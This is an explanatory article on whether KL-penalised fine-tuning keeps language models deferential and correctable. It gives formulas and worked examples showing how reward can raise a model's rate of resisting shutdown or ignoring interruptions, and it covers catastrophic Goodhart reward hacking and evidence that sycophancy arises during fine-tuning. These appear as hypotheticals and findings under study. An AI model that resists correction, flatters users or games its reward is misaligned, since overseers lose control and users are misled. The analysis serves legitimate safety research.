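# Does KL-anchored fine-tuning preserve deference and controllability in language models?

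## What is KL-anchored fine-tuning, and why might it keep a model deferential?

KL-anchored fine-tuning trains a language model to score highly on some measure of quality, called the reward, while penalizing it for moving away from an earlier version of itself, called the anchor or reference model. The penalty uses Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers adopted the method for language models mainly because models trained on reward alone began to produce repetitive or broken text. Some people in AI safety have since seen a second use for it. Human writing contains many people who accept correction, and a model that imitates this writing may become willing to accept it too. The penalty might then stop later training from weakening that willingness.

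### The training stages

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response, so one can treat the model as a probability distribution over texts. In pretraining, developers adjust the network until it predicts a very large body of mostly human-written text well. The resulting base model does little besides continue text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

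Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect examples of the responses they want from an assistant and train the model to predict them. One or more further stages then optimise the model for some score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then generates its own responses, and training makes those that the reward model rates highly more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps this loop but takes the reward from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and uses a reference model in its loss.

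### Reward minus distance

In the anchored version of RLHF or RLVR, the developer tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, and π is the model in training, which gives y the probability π(y | x). The reward is r(x, y), and E[…] is an average over prompts and over responses generated by π. The reference model π_ref stays frozen. The penalty weight β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset movement away from π_ref. At β = 0.1, a KL increase of one nat (the unit of KL under natural logarithms) lowers the objective unless the average reward rises by at least 0.1. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the scale of the reward.

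The divergence is itself an average:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)], with y drawn from π

*Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training gives the few lines of code that estimate the KL divergence. The method is to generate a response, look up the log-probability of each of its tokens under both models, and add up the differences.

The order of the two models in the KL matters. The average runs over the trained model's responses, so the penalty is large when that model gives responses the reference would rarely give. Suppose the reference accepts a correction 95 times in 100 and resists it 5 times. Training away all the resistance incurs a penalty of log(1/0.95), about 0.05 nats, while training away all the acceptance incurs log(1/0.05), about 3 nats, which is nearly sixty times as much. The penalty is therefore much larger for losing a common behaviour than a rare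 one. If the two models were swapped, either change would make the penalty infinite, because the trained model would have to keep some probability on everything the reference can produce. SFT minimises the KL in this second direction, with the example data in place of the reference.

Lambert recounts that in the first RLHF work on language models, researchers chose a target KL and used a controller to adjust β during training. The controller raised β when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below, by at most 2 per cent at a time. Runs with different random seeds then reached the same KL budget, the total divergence that a model uses. Later developers mostly switched to a small constant β, so they find the budget by measuring it during training.

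### The optimum, and its reading as a Bayesian update

The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimal model, π_opt, gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z(x), which only makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof expands KL(π ‖ π_opt) into KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E[r]/β + log Z. The first two terms equal the objective divided by −β, and log Z does not depend on π. Maximising the objective therefore minimises KL(π ‖ π_opt), which is zero only when π equals π_opt.

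DPO starts from the same formula. Solving it for the reward gives β · log(π_opt/π_ref) plus β · log Z. The Z term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so preference pairs are enough for training. The reference model stays in the loss without a separate KL penalty.

For deference, the useful form is the ratio between two responses a and b:

π_opt(a) / π_opt(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

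If accepting and resisting a correction earn the same reward, the optimal model keeps the reference model's ratio of their probabilities. If resisting earns more, the odds of resisting grow exponentially with the reward difference divided by β. For example, when the reference model again resists in 5 per cent of cases and resisting earns one extra unit of reward, the optimal model resists in about 12.5 per cent of cases at β = 1 and 99.9 per cent at β = 0.1.

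*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as an update of beliefs. Bayes' theorem gives a posterior probability by multiplying a prior probability by the weight of new evidence and rescaling. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. When β is small, the reward counts as evidence strong enough to overrule the prior.

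They argue that without a KL penalty, training favours a model that puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect. They call this distribution collapse. In an example from a companion blog post, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, researchers gave a model a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and nothing extra for repeats, yet it still ended up mentioning Paris as often as possible. With the penalty, low-scoring texts become less likely but remain possible, which is why the model keeps its original fluency and variety.

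Korbak and colleagues concede that the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and that the Bayesian view so far gives little help in choosing settings such as β. They also note that a developer can fail either by defining the wrong posterior or by defining the right one and training a model that does not reach it. In *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, Yun, Kim and colleagues criticise the standard RLHF objective more harshly, writing that, seen as a loss plus a regulariser, it lacks theoretical justification and rewards deterministic output. With a fixed β and a bounded reward, the formula above still gives nonzero probability to every response the reference model can produce, so their criticism applies most when β is very small relative to the differences in reward.

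Commenters under the blog post also objected that if diversity or caution matters, it belongs in the reward, and that staying close to the original text is a hack. The reply was that this depends on how the model is used. Closeness to human knowledge and ways of reasoning may be valuable in itself for a conversational oracle, but may have only instrumental value for a decision-maker acting in the world. Shutdown is mostly a question about decision-makers, so the case for the anchor there has to rest on its effect on behaviour.

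### From human text to deference

The hope that KL-anchored fine-tuning will keep a model deferential starts with the text the model learned to predict. People in novels, emails and forum threads admit mistakes, follow instructions they dislike and stop work when a supervisor tells them to. They also refuse, stall and cover things up. A model that predicts such text well has to reproduce both kinds of behavior, each about as often as the context makes likely. When the context is a helpful assistant talking to the people in charge of it, deference seems more likely than resistance.

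Fine-tuning may then select a whole character and not only a set of answers. On the persona selection model, as Forethought, in *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, describes it, training a model to say X in response to Y teaches it to be the kind of entity in the pretraining data that would say X. A moderate amount of training in courteous, careful answers might thus bring along a person who also takes correction well. (By the same logic, examples in the voice of a stubborn person would bring along stubbornness.)

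If the reward doesn't depend on how the model responds to correction, the optimal model under the KL penalty keeps the base model's ratio of acceptance to resistance. If the reward favours resistance, the extra reward must outweigh the penalty for moving away from the base model. Steven Byrnes, who is pessimistic about future systems, accepts part of the premise, arguing in *Foom & Doom 2* that pretraining is safer than reinforcement learning. How base models respond to correction is an empirical question, and some writers doubt that a model that imitates people is a safe anchor at all.

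Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, had earlier proposed a similar idea, quantilisation, as an alternative to maximising. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantiliser takes a trusted distribution of actions, for instance actions weighted by how likely a person is to perform them, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top slice. Taylor proved that using the top 10 per cent causes at most ten times the expected harm of using the trusted distribution, and using the top 1 per cent at most a hundred times, because no action becomes more than ten, or a hundred, times as likely as it was. If the trusted distribution would disable an off switch once in 10,000 actions, a top-10-per-cent quantiliser does it at most once in 1,000. *When to use quantilization* explains that quantilising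 obtains the most utility possible under a given limit on how much likelier any action may become.

A top-10-per-cent quantiliser is log 10, or about 2.3 nats, from its trusted distribution, so it can be compared with a KL budget. But the quantiliser limits each action to ten times its trusted probability, while the KL penalty depends on an average across actions. In the example above, β = 0.1 raised resistance from 5 to 99.9 per cent; the quantiliser could have raised it to at most 50 per cent. MIRI notes that quantilisation depends heavily on the choice of trusted distribution and behaves poorly in repeated games. The second weakness matters for a model that takes hundreds of actions in one task, because a factor of ten per action compounds.

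It is also unclear whether staying close to the reference model constrains a model's plans or mainly its wording. The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that limiting changes in the distribution over actions makes models less prone to bizarre solutions, though it grants that limiting changes in outcomes is the real goal. A commenter replied that the penalty works mostly sentence by sentence, so it keeps the English natural but does little to restrain plans, and a model can still reason its way to blatant reward hacking in well-written paragraphs. This is an untested intuition, but the formula lends it some support, because a decision to ignore an instruction, written in ordinary prose, is penalized only to the extent that it was unlikely under the reference model.

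### Agreeing with users and yielding to overseers

The everyday word "deference" covers two behaviours that need to be distinguished here. Sycophancy is endorsing a user's stated or implied view because the user holds it, even when it is wrong. Deference to oversight is accepting correction, instruction limits or shutdown from those responsible for the system.

The usual starting point for the latter is Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates their four conditions. A corrigible agent

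- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut it down as the system evolves.

Thorstad considers the narrower problem, close to the first condition, of designing agents that shut down on request in specified circumstances, do not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

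A corrigible system can tell its programmer that the programmer is mistaken and then shut down, so corrigibility does not require sharing anyone's opinion. It does depend on who is asking. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing that person, and *Corrigibility Transformation* limits it to changes "requested through designated channels". A member of the public using a chatbot is not such a channel, so a model that pleases that user by dropping its operator's restrictions is deferring less to its overseers.

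Sycophancy and deference to oversight can move in opposite directions because training rewards them separately. RLHF rewards human approval, which a model can win by agreeing with people, but the training data may contain no shutdown orders. Sycophancy can then rise while deference stays the same. In RLVR on long programming tasks, there may be no opinion to flatter, but a run that stops early passes no tests, so training pushes against deference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that net benefit and corrigibility are logically independent, so a useful model is not necessarily a corrigible one.

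Soares and colleagues argue that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can achieve more of the goal if it keeps running. They also show that rewarding an agent for shutting down is hard to get right. If the reward is too low, the agent gains by keeping people from pressing the shutdown button, and if it is too high, the agent gains by getting them to press it. Thorstad replies that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals taken together, which could include respect for human preferences. The argument therefore needs further assumptions about what the goals are and how much weight each has, and the hope about human text is in effect a claim about those weights.

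The two behaviours overlap at one point. Telling overseers what they would like to hear breaks the second condition, and an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to do it, because it benefits if its programmers believe the goal is right. Agreeableness towards an overseer is therefore weak evidence of deference.

Soares and colleagues also doubted that penalties could produce corrigibility, comparing them to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to compete with a heating coil that burns the bread. They had in mind penalties for specific offences such as deception, which give an agent reason to look for methods that the definition of the offence misses. The KL penalty doesn't define offences, so there is no such definition to get around. But the rest of the objection still applies, because where reward favours resistance, the penalty opposes that incentive without removing it.

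Controllability, a separate property, is operators' actual ability to stop, correct or confine the system, as shown by its behaviour. A model may say it would accept shutdown but then carry on with its task, while another may object at length but have no means of resisting.

### Whose habits the anchor keeps

The hope concerns human text, but the penalty measures distance from π_ref, which is often not the base model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reference as the general model from the previous training stage. In a standard RLHF pipeline, that is the SFT model. The penalty then discourages the model from losing behavior it learned from the example responses in SFT, whether that is flattering users or stopping when told to.

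Ordinary SFT has no anchor. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends towards solutions close in KL to its starting point, whereas SFT can end arbitrarily far from the base model. Lambert cites a navigation test in which the examiners changed the rules after training. Accuracy rose from 80.8 per cent to 91.8 per cent after reinforcement learning but fell to 1.3 per cent after SFT. The test measured a skill rather than a disposition to accept correction, but it shows how much a model can lose during the stage that produces the anchor. Later stages add to the problem if each uses the previous stage's model as its reference, because no penalty then counts the drift from earlier stages.

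Many recent recipes have no KL penalty. Lambert reports that developers of reasoning models often dropped it, that the GLM-5 team removed it in 2026 to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI trains its Kimi models without a reference model. His group found that a small penalty made collapse less severe in a terminal-using agent but lowered its reward, and settled on β = 0. Models trained without the penalty still tend to stay close to the starting model, as Shenfeld and colleagues measured, but this tendency comes from training on the model's own samples, and there is no β that developers can raise to strengthen it.

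## What does a KL penalty guarantee about any one behaviour?

With a KL penalty, the resulting KL budget limits how much more often the trained model can show a particular behaviour than the reference model did. This limit is fairly loose for rare behaviours. Because developers usually measure KL as an average over prompts, the limit can also allow behaviour to change completely on prompts that seldom come up.

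### The bound for a single behaviour

Take any behaviour that a response either shows or does not show, such as resisting a shutdown request. On a given prompt, the reference model shows it with probability q and the trained model with probability p. Sorting all possible responses into these two groups splits the KL divergence into three parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = kl(p, q) + p · KL(within "yes") + (1 − p) · KL(within "no")

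where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The first part, kl(p, q), measures the change in how often the behaviour occurs. The other two measure changes in the distribution of responses that show it and in the distribution of those that don't. A KL divergence is never negative, so the total is at least kl(p, q). The total equals kl(p, q) when training changes only how often the behaviour occurs and leaves both distributions the same as in the reference model.

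With q at 1 per cent, a budget of 1 nat therefore allows p of up to about 36 per cent, and making the behaviour certain costs ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

| Reference frequency q | Highest p at 0.1 nats | Highest p at 1 nat | Cost of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 96% | 1.2 nats |
| 1% | 8% | 36% | 4.6 nats |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 16% | 9.2 nats |
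| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 13.8 nats |

A behaviour's rarity before fine-tuning limits its increase less than one might expect, because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of its original probability, q. A one-in-a-million behaviour is 10,000 times rarer than a 1 per cent behaviour, but it can still rise to 9.5 per cent within a KL divergence of 1 nat.

Only a behaviour with q = 0 stays impossible, since any p above zero would then make the KL infinite. Lambert therefore describes the optimum as staying inside the reference's support, the set of responses to which the reference gives some probability. But language models give every token a probability above zero, so that set includes every possible text unless the sampling rule discards unlikely tokens. Without such a rule, the optimum also gives every text some probability, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*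 (2025) treats as protection against collapse onto a few outputs. A model at the optimum would therefore still sometimes accept shutdown, however strongly a finite reward opposes it, though perhaps only one time in a billion.

A model can lose a behaviour altogether with a KL of only −ln(1 − q), where q is the share of responses in which the reference shows that behaviour. For a habit that appears in 10 per cent of the reference's responses, such as volunteering that a safeguard has broken, that is 0.11 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked the KL in both directions during reinforcement learning. Raising the penalty weight β sharply reduced the penalised KL, but the KL with the two models swapped, which grows when a model drops behaviours the reference shows, fell much more slowly. A low penalised KL is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its less common habits.

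### How far reward moves the behaviour

The bound gives the largest change that a budget permits, and the reward determines how much of it the optimum uses. Suppose reward differs only by whether the behaviour occurs, with a gap of Δ in its favour. Adding up the optimal model's probabilities in each group extends the earlier ratio between two responses to the behaviour as a whole:

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) · exp(Δ/β)

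so the odds of the behaviour rise by a factor of exp(Δ/β). If the reference shows it 30 per cent of the time, a Δ/β of 1 raises it to about 54 per cent and uses about 0.12 nats. A Δ/β of 3 raises it to about 90 per cent and uses about 0.78 nats.

Rewards usually vary within each group as well. The factor is then the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's "yes" responses divided by the same average over its "no" responses, and the highest rewards dominate both averages. Suppose accepting a correction always gets a reward of 1, while resisting gets 2 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The average reward for resisting is only 0.2. Yet at β = 0.2, resisting rises from 5 per cent of responses under the reference to about 44 per cent at the optimum, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few resisting responses with a reward of 2.

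Training only approaches this optimum. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a model's shortfall on the penalised objective equals β times its KL divergence from the optimal model. At β = 0.05, a shortfall of 0.05 units of reward therefore means a divergence of one nat. If the optimal model shows a behaviour in 1 per cent of responses, the trained model may then show it in up to 36 per cent.

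*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts qualitatively that, under pass/fail rewards and a small β, a network that cannot represent the optimum tends towards a few passing outputs, because repeating one passing answer is easier to learn than giving all of them in the right proportions. If this is right, deferential answers that pass could disappear even where the optimum would preserve them.

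### Selective trading

The penalty depends on the model's total divergence from the reference, regardless of which trait changed. Suppose flattery and resistance to correction are independent under the reference, and their rewards add. The optimum then multiplies each trait's odds by its own factor, and the total KL is the sum of the two traits' KLs. If only flattery is given extra reward, with Δ/β = 3, it rises from 30 to 90 per cent, resistance stays at 5 per cent, and the KL is 0.78 nats. If only resistance is given that extra reward, it rises from 5 to about 51 per cent and the KL is 0.87 nats. These models behave very differently, but a developer who looks only at the total KL could hardly tell them apart.

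The optimal policy diverges from the reference model where doing so raises reward the most, and it stops shifting a trait once further change would add less than β units of reward per nat. The first small shifts add almost no divergence. Raising resistance from 5 to 6 per cent adds about 0.001 nats, so even a slight reward gap has some effect.

Pass/fail rewards limit the trade because deferential responses can pass too. Suppose runs that ignore an interruption always pass their tests, while a fraction s of the runs that accept it pass. With rewards of 1 and 0, the odds of ignoring the interruption rise by a factor of at most 1/s. At β = 0.05, the fixed setting that Lambert gives for the open-instruct training code, they rise by almost that factor. The odds double if half of the deferential runs pass, and increase a thousandfold if one in a thousand does. Deference is therefore most at risk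 on tasks that a model rarely completes without breaking its instructions.

Traits are often correlated, so one can change without being rewarded itself. Suppose the reference model is persistent in 20 per cent of its responses, and ignores an interruption in 20 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. Overall, it ignores 4.8 per cent of interruptions. If training raises persistence to 90 per cent and leaves the other two rates unchanged, the model will ignore about 18 per cent, even though ignoring interruptions was never rewarded. Similarly, the effect of approval-based training on sycophancy depends on how agreement and reward covary in the reference model's responses.

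Swapping the two models in the KL penalty would make less-rewarded strategies lose share more slowly. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for the swapped penalty, under which their share shrinks roughly in proportion to β/Δ instead of exponentially. If the reference model accepts correction 95 per cent of the time and Δ/β is 10 in favour of resisting, acceptance falls to about 0.09 per cent under the usual penalty and to about 9 per cent under the swapped one. The paper still classes the swapped penalty as a failure, because a large enough reward gap overcomes it too.

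### Rare prompts and single tokens

The bound applies to one prompt at a time, but the KL that developers usually report is an average over prompts. Suppose shutdown requests make up one in 10,000 training prompts and the reference model accepts 99 per cent of them. If the model is trained to resist every one, its KL from the reference is 4.6 nats on those prompts, but this adds less than 0.0005 nats to the average.

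*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that the objective separates into one problem per prompt, so the odds factor at the optimum is the same whether a prompt makes up half of the training data or a ten-thousandth. This separation is only approximate in a real network, which shares its weights across prompts. The network gets little direct training on rare prompts, so its behaviour on them depends mostly on how training on common prompts generalises. If the training prompts include no shutdown requests, neither the reward nor the penalty applies to such requests.

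One remedy is to limit the KL divergence on each prompt separately. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the constraint this way. In the example, a limit of 1 nat per prompt would keep the probability of resisting any given shutdown request below about 36 per cent. However, developers can only check the limit on prompts they sample.

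A small KL per token can also allow a large change in behaviour, because the KL for a whole response is the sum over its tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token response has a KL of 5 nats, which is enough to turn a 1 per cent behaviour into a certainty. For an agent, the sum runs over a whole episode, so 0.02 nats per action adds up to 6 nats after 300 actions.

The sum also penalises some changes much less than others. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which concerns training without labelled answers, argues from it that a model can't distort its reasoning throughout a response without a large penalty, because the penalty grows with the number of positions changed. But a decision may take only one position. If the word "yes" or "no" settles whether the model will stop, training can change that word and leave the rest of the text as the reference would have continued it. This adds at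 most 4.6 nats to the sum if the reference chose the new word 1 per cent of the time. A change of style that adds 0.05 nats at each of 500 tokens adds 25 nats in total. To this extent at least, the forum commenter was right to suspect that the penalty protects wording more than plans.

### Best-of-N

Developers can also optimise without training, by best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Researchers long calculated the KL divergence of this procedure with the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 3.2 nats at N = 64. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, the reference model gives two answers with equal probability and the reward prefers one. The true KL cannot exceed ln 2, about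 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when every individual response is very unlikely, which is generally true of long texts.

Best-of-N limits any single behaviour much more tightly than an equivalent KL budget does. The selected response can show the behaviour only if at least one of the N samples does, so selection can make the behaviour at most N times as likely as it is under the reference. The quantiliser limits individual actions in the same way. If the reference shows a behaviour once in 10,000 responses, best-of-64 can raise its probability to at most 0.64 per cent, whereas the equivalent KL budget of 3.2 nats would allow about 42 per cent. The difference is smaller for a behaviour at 1 per cent, which could reach 47 per cent under best-of-64 and about 80 per cent under the KL budget.

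This limit doesn't ensure that the selected answers are good. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) tested best-of-N with up to 1,024 samples on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy first rose with N, then often fell while the reward model's scores kept rising.

### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

The discussion so far has taken the developer's specified reward as given. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL penalty still helps when the reward is wrong. They write measured reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is error. The answer depends on the tail of X's distribution, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

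Their first theorem is that if measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some other distribution has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. The construction raises the probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is the desired increase in average reward. Each of those rewards is at least t, so the average rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P(U > t)), where P(U > t) is the reference model's probability of a reward above t. This bound shrinks to zero as t grows because the tail is heavy.

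Suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and let c be 10. At t = 1,000, the new model produces an extreme reward in 1 per cent of responses, and its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.15 nats. At t = 100,000, it does so in 0.01 per cent of responses, and the divergence is about 0.0024 nats. The average reward rises by roughly 10 or more in both cases. If the reference had a light tail instead, with probability e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, the divergence would be about 10 nats at both thresholds.

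True utility hardly changes, because the model behaves as before in nearly all its responses. The second theorem shows that if true utility V is light-tailed, a KL near zero keeps its average near the reference model's. Measured reward can therefore grow without limit while true utility ends up no higher than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A third theorem extends the result to language models, where each step appends a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. The KL bound keeps the exploit rare but does not limit how extreme it is.

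By contrast, if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal model's true utility grows without bound as β approaches zero. The authors doubt that independence holds in practice, and light tails alone aren't enough. In their counterexample, errors vary widely for responses of middling quality and are zero for all others, so selecting for ever higher measured reward leads back to middling responses. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why true quality fell in earlier experiments as optimisation continued.

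The negative theorems show that bad low-KL models exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, it is more likely that reward and KL both keep growing. They are more worried about runs that cap the KL or steer it towards a target, as the first RLHF work on language models did. In such a run, making a rare exploit more extreme raises measured reward without adding KL, so the model may gain more by giving up quality than by exploiting less often. Bounded rewards, including pass/fail rewards, rule out the theorem's infinite gains, but bounding a reward can introduce its own error, such as making a trading agent indifferent to very large losses.

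Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed, except for an ambiguous result when Starling scored random tokens. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none that a policy could exploit while keeping KL divergence low. Using the best one in 1 per cent of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by less than 0.03. These results cover only two fairly small reward models and a limited search, and light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

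Later measurements are mixed. Hsu and colleagues estimated tails separately for 500 prompts and found a range from light to heavy. But they first scaled rewards between 0 and 1, so "heavy" here means that many responses score near the maximum, which is not the condition in the theorem. Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under a KL penalty and scored its responses with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed as the KL grew, while the training reward generally kept rising. In a second experiment, they trained a model to find token sequences that a reward model overrates. Heavier tails emerged without transforming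 the rewards, and the independent score again eventually fell.

In both experiments, the independent scores held up better when Zhang and colleagues replaced KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalises large increases in the probability of particular responses more heavily. This also tightens the bound on a single behaviour. With Rényi divergence of order 2, a limit of 1 nat lets a 1 per cent behaviour rise to about 14 per cent instead of 36, and a one-in-10,000 behaviour to about 1.3 per cent instead of 16. The divergence needed to make a behaviour certain is the same under both measures. Some of the improvement in the scores may come from a stronger penalty, since the experiments used β = 1 throughout and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL.

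## Is the deference in the pretrained model, and at which training stage does sycophancy appear?

Recent open base models already lean towards the opinions and claims in their prompts, though older OpenAI base models hardly did. Later training changes how much a model leans and on which questions. On several tests the largest increase comes before any preference training, often during SFT, so a model can already be sycophantic when it becomes the anchor. These tests all measure agreement with users. None includes shutdown requests or operator corrections, so they are only indirect evidence about deference to oversight.

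### The dispute over base models

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a test of whether models agree with a user's opinions. Each question opens with a short biography in which the user states a view on politics, philosophy or research in natural language processing (NLP). The model then chooses between two options, one of which matches that view. A model that ignored the biography would match it about half the time. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, recount that large pretrained models already agreed with the user in this test, and that RLHF neither added to the tendency nor removed it. Agreement grew with model size and was similar at every number of RLHF steps, including zero. (Perez and colleagues also asked models at zero steps about shutdown, but stated self-preservation is a separate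 behaviour.)

The result surprised some readers because the prompt tells a base model almost nothing about the assistant whose reply it has to predict, so one might not expect its predictions to favor the user's opinion. Perez and colleagues found the result worrying but not very strange, because internet text contains many conversations between people with similar views.

A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist then ran the NLP questions on OpenAI's models, using samples of 200 to 400 questions, and found a different pattern:

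| Model | Training | Average probability of the matching answer |
|---|---|---|
| curie | base | 48% |
| davinci | base | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | base | 57% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | SFT | 53% |
| text-davinci-001 | FeedME | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO | 93% |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the reinforcement learning algorithm of early RLHF. FeedME was OpenAI's name for supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated highly. Text-davinci-002's score therefore shows that a model can agree with users almost every time without reinforcement learning. Human approval may have played a part, since the labellers' ratings decided which outputs the model learned from. But text-davinci-001 had the same type of training and reached only 60 per cent, so the training method can't be the whole explanation.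 OpenAI may have used different feedback data for the two models.

A more careful re-run in 2023 measured sycophancy at 53.7 per cent for davinci and 53.5 per cent for davinci-002, a newer base model. A commenter who worked at OpenAI reported 56.7 per cent for GPT-4's base model on 1,000 questions. OpenAI's base models did not become noticeably more sycophantic with size.

Readers looked for a difference in method. Anthropic's prompt ended with the start of the assistant's reply, "I believe the best answer is", which the re-test had left out. Putting it back moved davinci up to 56.7 per cent and davinci-002 down to 52.6 per cent. One of the Anthropic authors asked about the statistic. The original paper counted how often the matching answer was the more probable one, whereas the re-test averaged its probability. A model that always gave the matching answer a probability of 55 per cent would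 score 100 on the count and 55 on the average, but the OpenAI results were much the same either way.

Others suspected that "zero steps" did not mean a base model. In earlier work, Anthropic had started RLHF from a model fine-tuned to behave as if its prompt contained fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. Such fine-tuning would easily have explained the agreement. Ethan Perez, the paper's first author, replied that the models in this paper had not been trained this way.

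With those explanations ruled out, the most likely remaining difference is what the models learned in pretraining, but neither company has published its corpus. Google's results don't settle the question. In a 2023 study cited by Yao and colleagues, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in base PaLM models with at least 62 billion parameters. Sycophancy increased with model size, and instruction tuning increased it further.

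Recent open base models agree with users more often than OpenAI's did. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, gave the Anthropic questions to the base models of SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On the NLP questions, these sided with the user in 67, 78 and 74 per cent of scored responses, respectively. The comparison with davinci is rough, because Yang and colleagues had another model judge free-form answers and discarded those that took no clear side. But davinci is much larger, with 175 billion parameters, so size alone is a poor explanation of why some base models agree with users and others don't.

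### Following a claim and giving up an answer

Part of the disagreement between studies comes from counting how often answers change. A user's remark changes an answer only if its influence outweighs the model's confidence, so a low count can mean that the remark had little influence or that the model's initial confidence was high.

Yao and colleagues measured these separately. They gave a model each multiple-choice question alone, then again after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read the probabilities of the option letters just before the model answered. The *gap* is how far, in log-odds, the model's own answer leads the option that the sentence names. The *push* is how much of that lead the sentence removes. The model can switch to the named option only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a base model has a gap of 1, its fine-tuned version has a gap of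 3, and the same sentence gives both a push of 2. The base model may switch but the fine-tuned model won't, even though the sentence influenced both equally.

The researchers tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each made up of a base model and the models trained from it. The bases were OLMo 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which counted twice because Meta and the makers of Tülu 3 both trained from it. They drew questions from four datasets and compared sentences on questions where the model had similar gaps. They also varied the speaker, from a professor who specialises in the topic to a stranger who gets such things wrong almost every time.

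Every base model already ranked these speakers in the same order as its fine-tuned versions, and a professor's claim influenced it more than a claim from an unreliable source. Fine-tuning changed the size of the effects and made models more resistant to changing their own answers.

This is probably the closest the base-model evidence comes to the hope about human text. Models seem to learn in pretraining to give some people's word more weight. But that weight depends on who is likely to be right, and an overseer's authority to stop a system does not depend on knowing more about the task than the system does. A model could give great weight to a professor's view of chemistry and still ignore an operator who tells it to stop.

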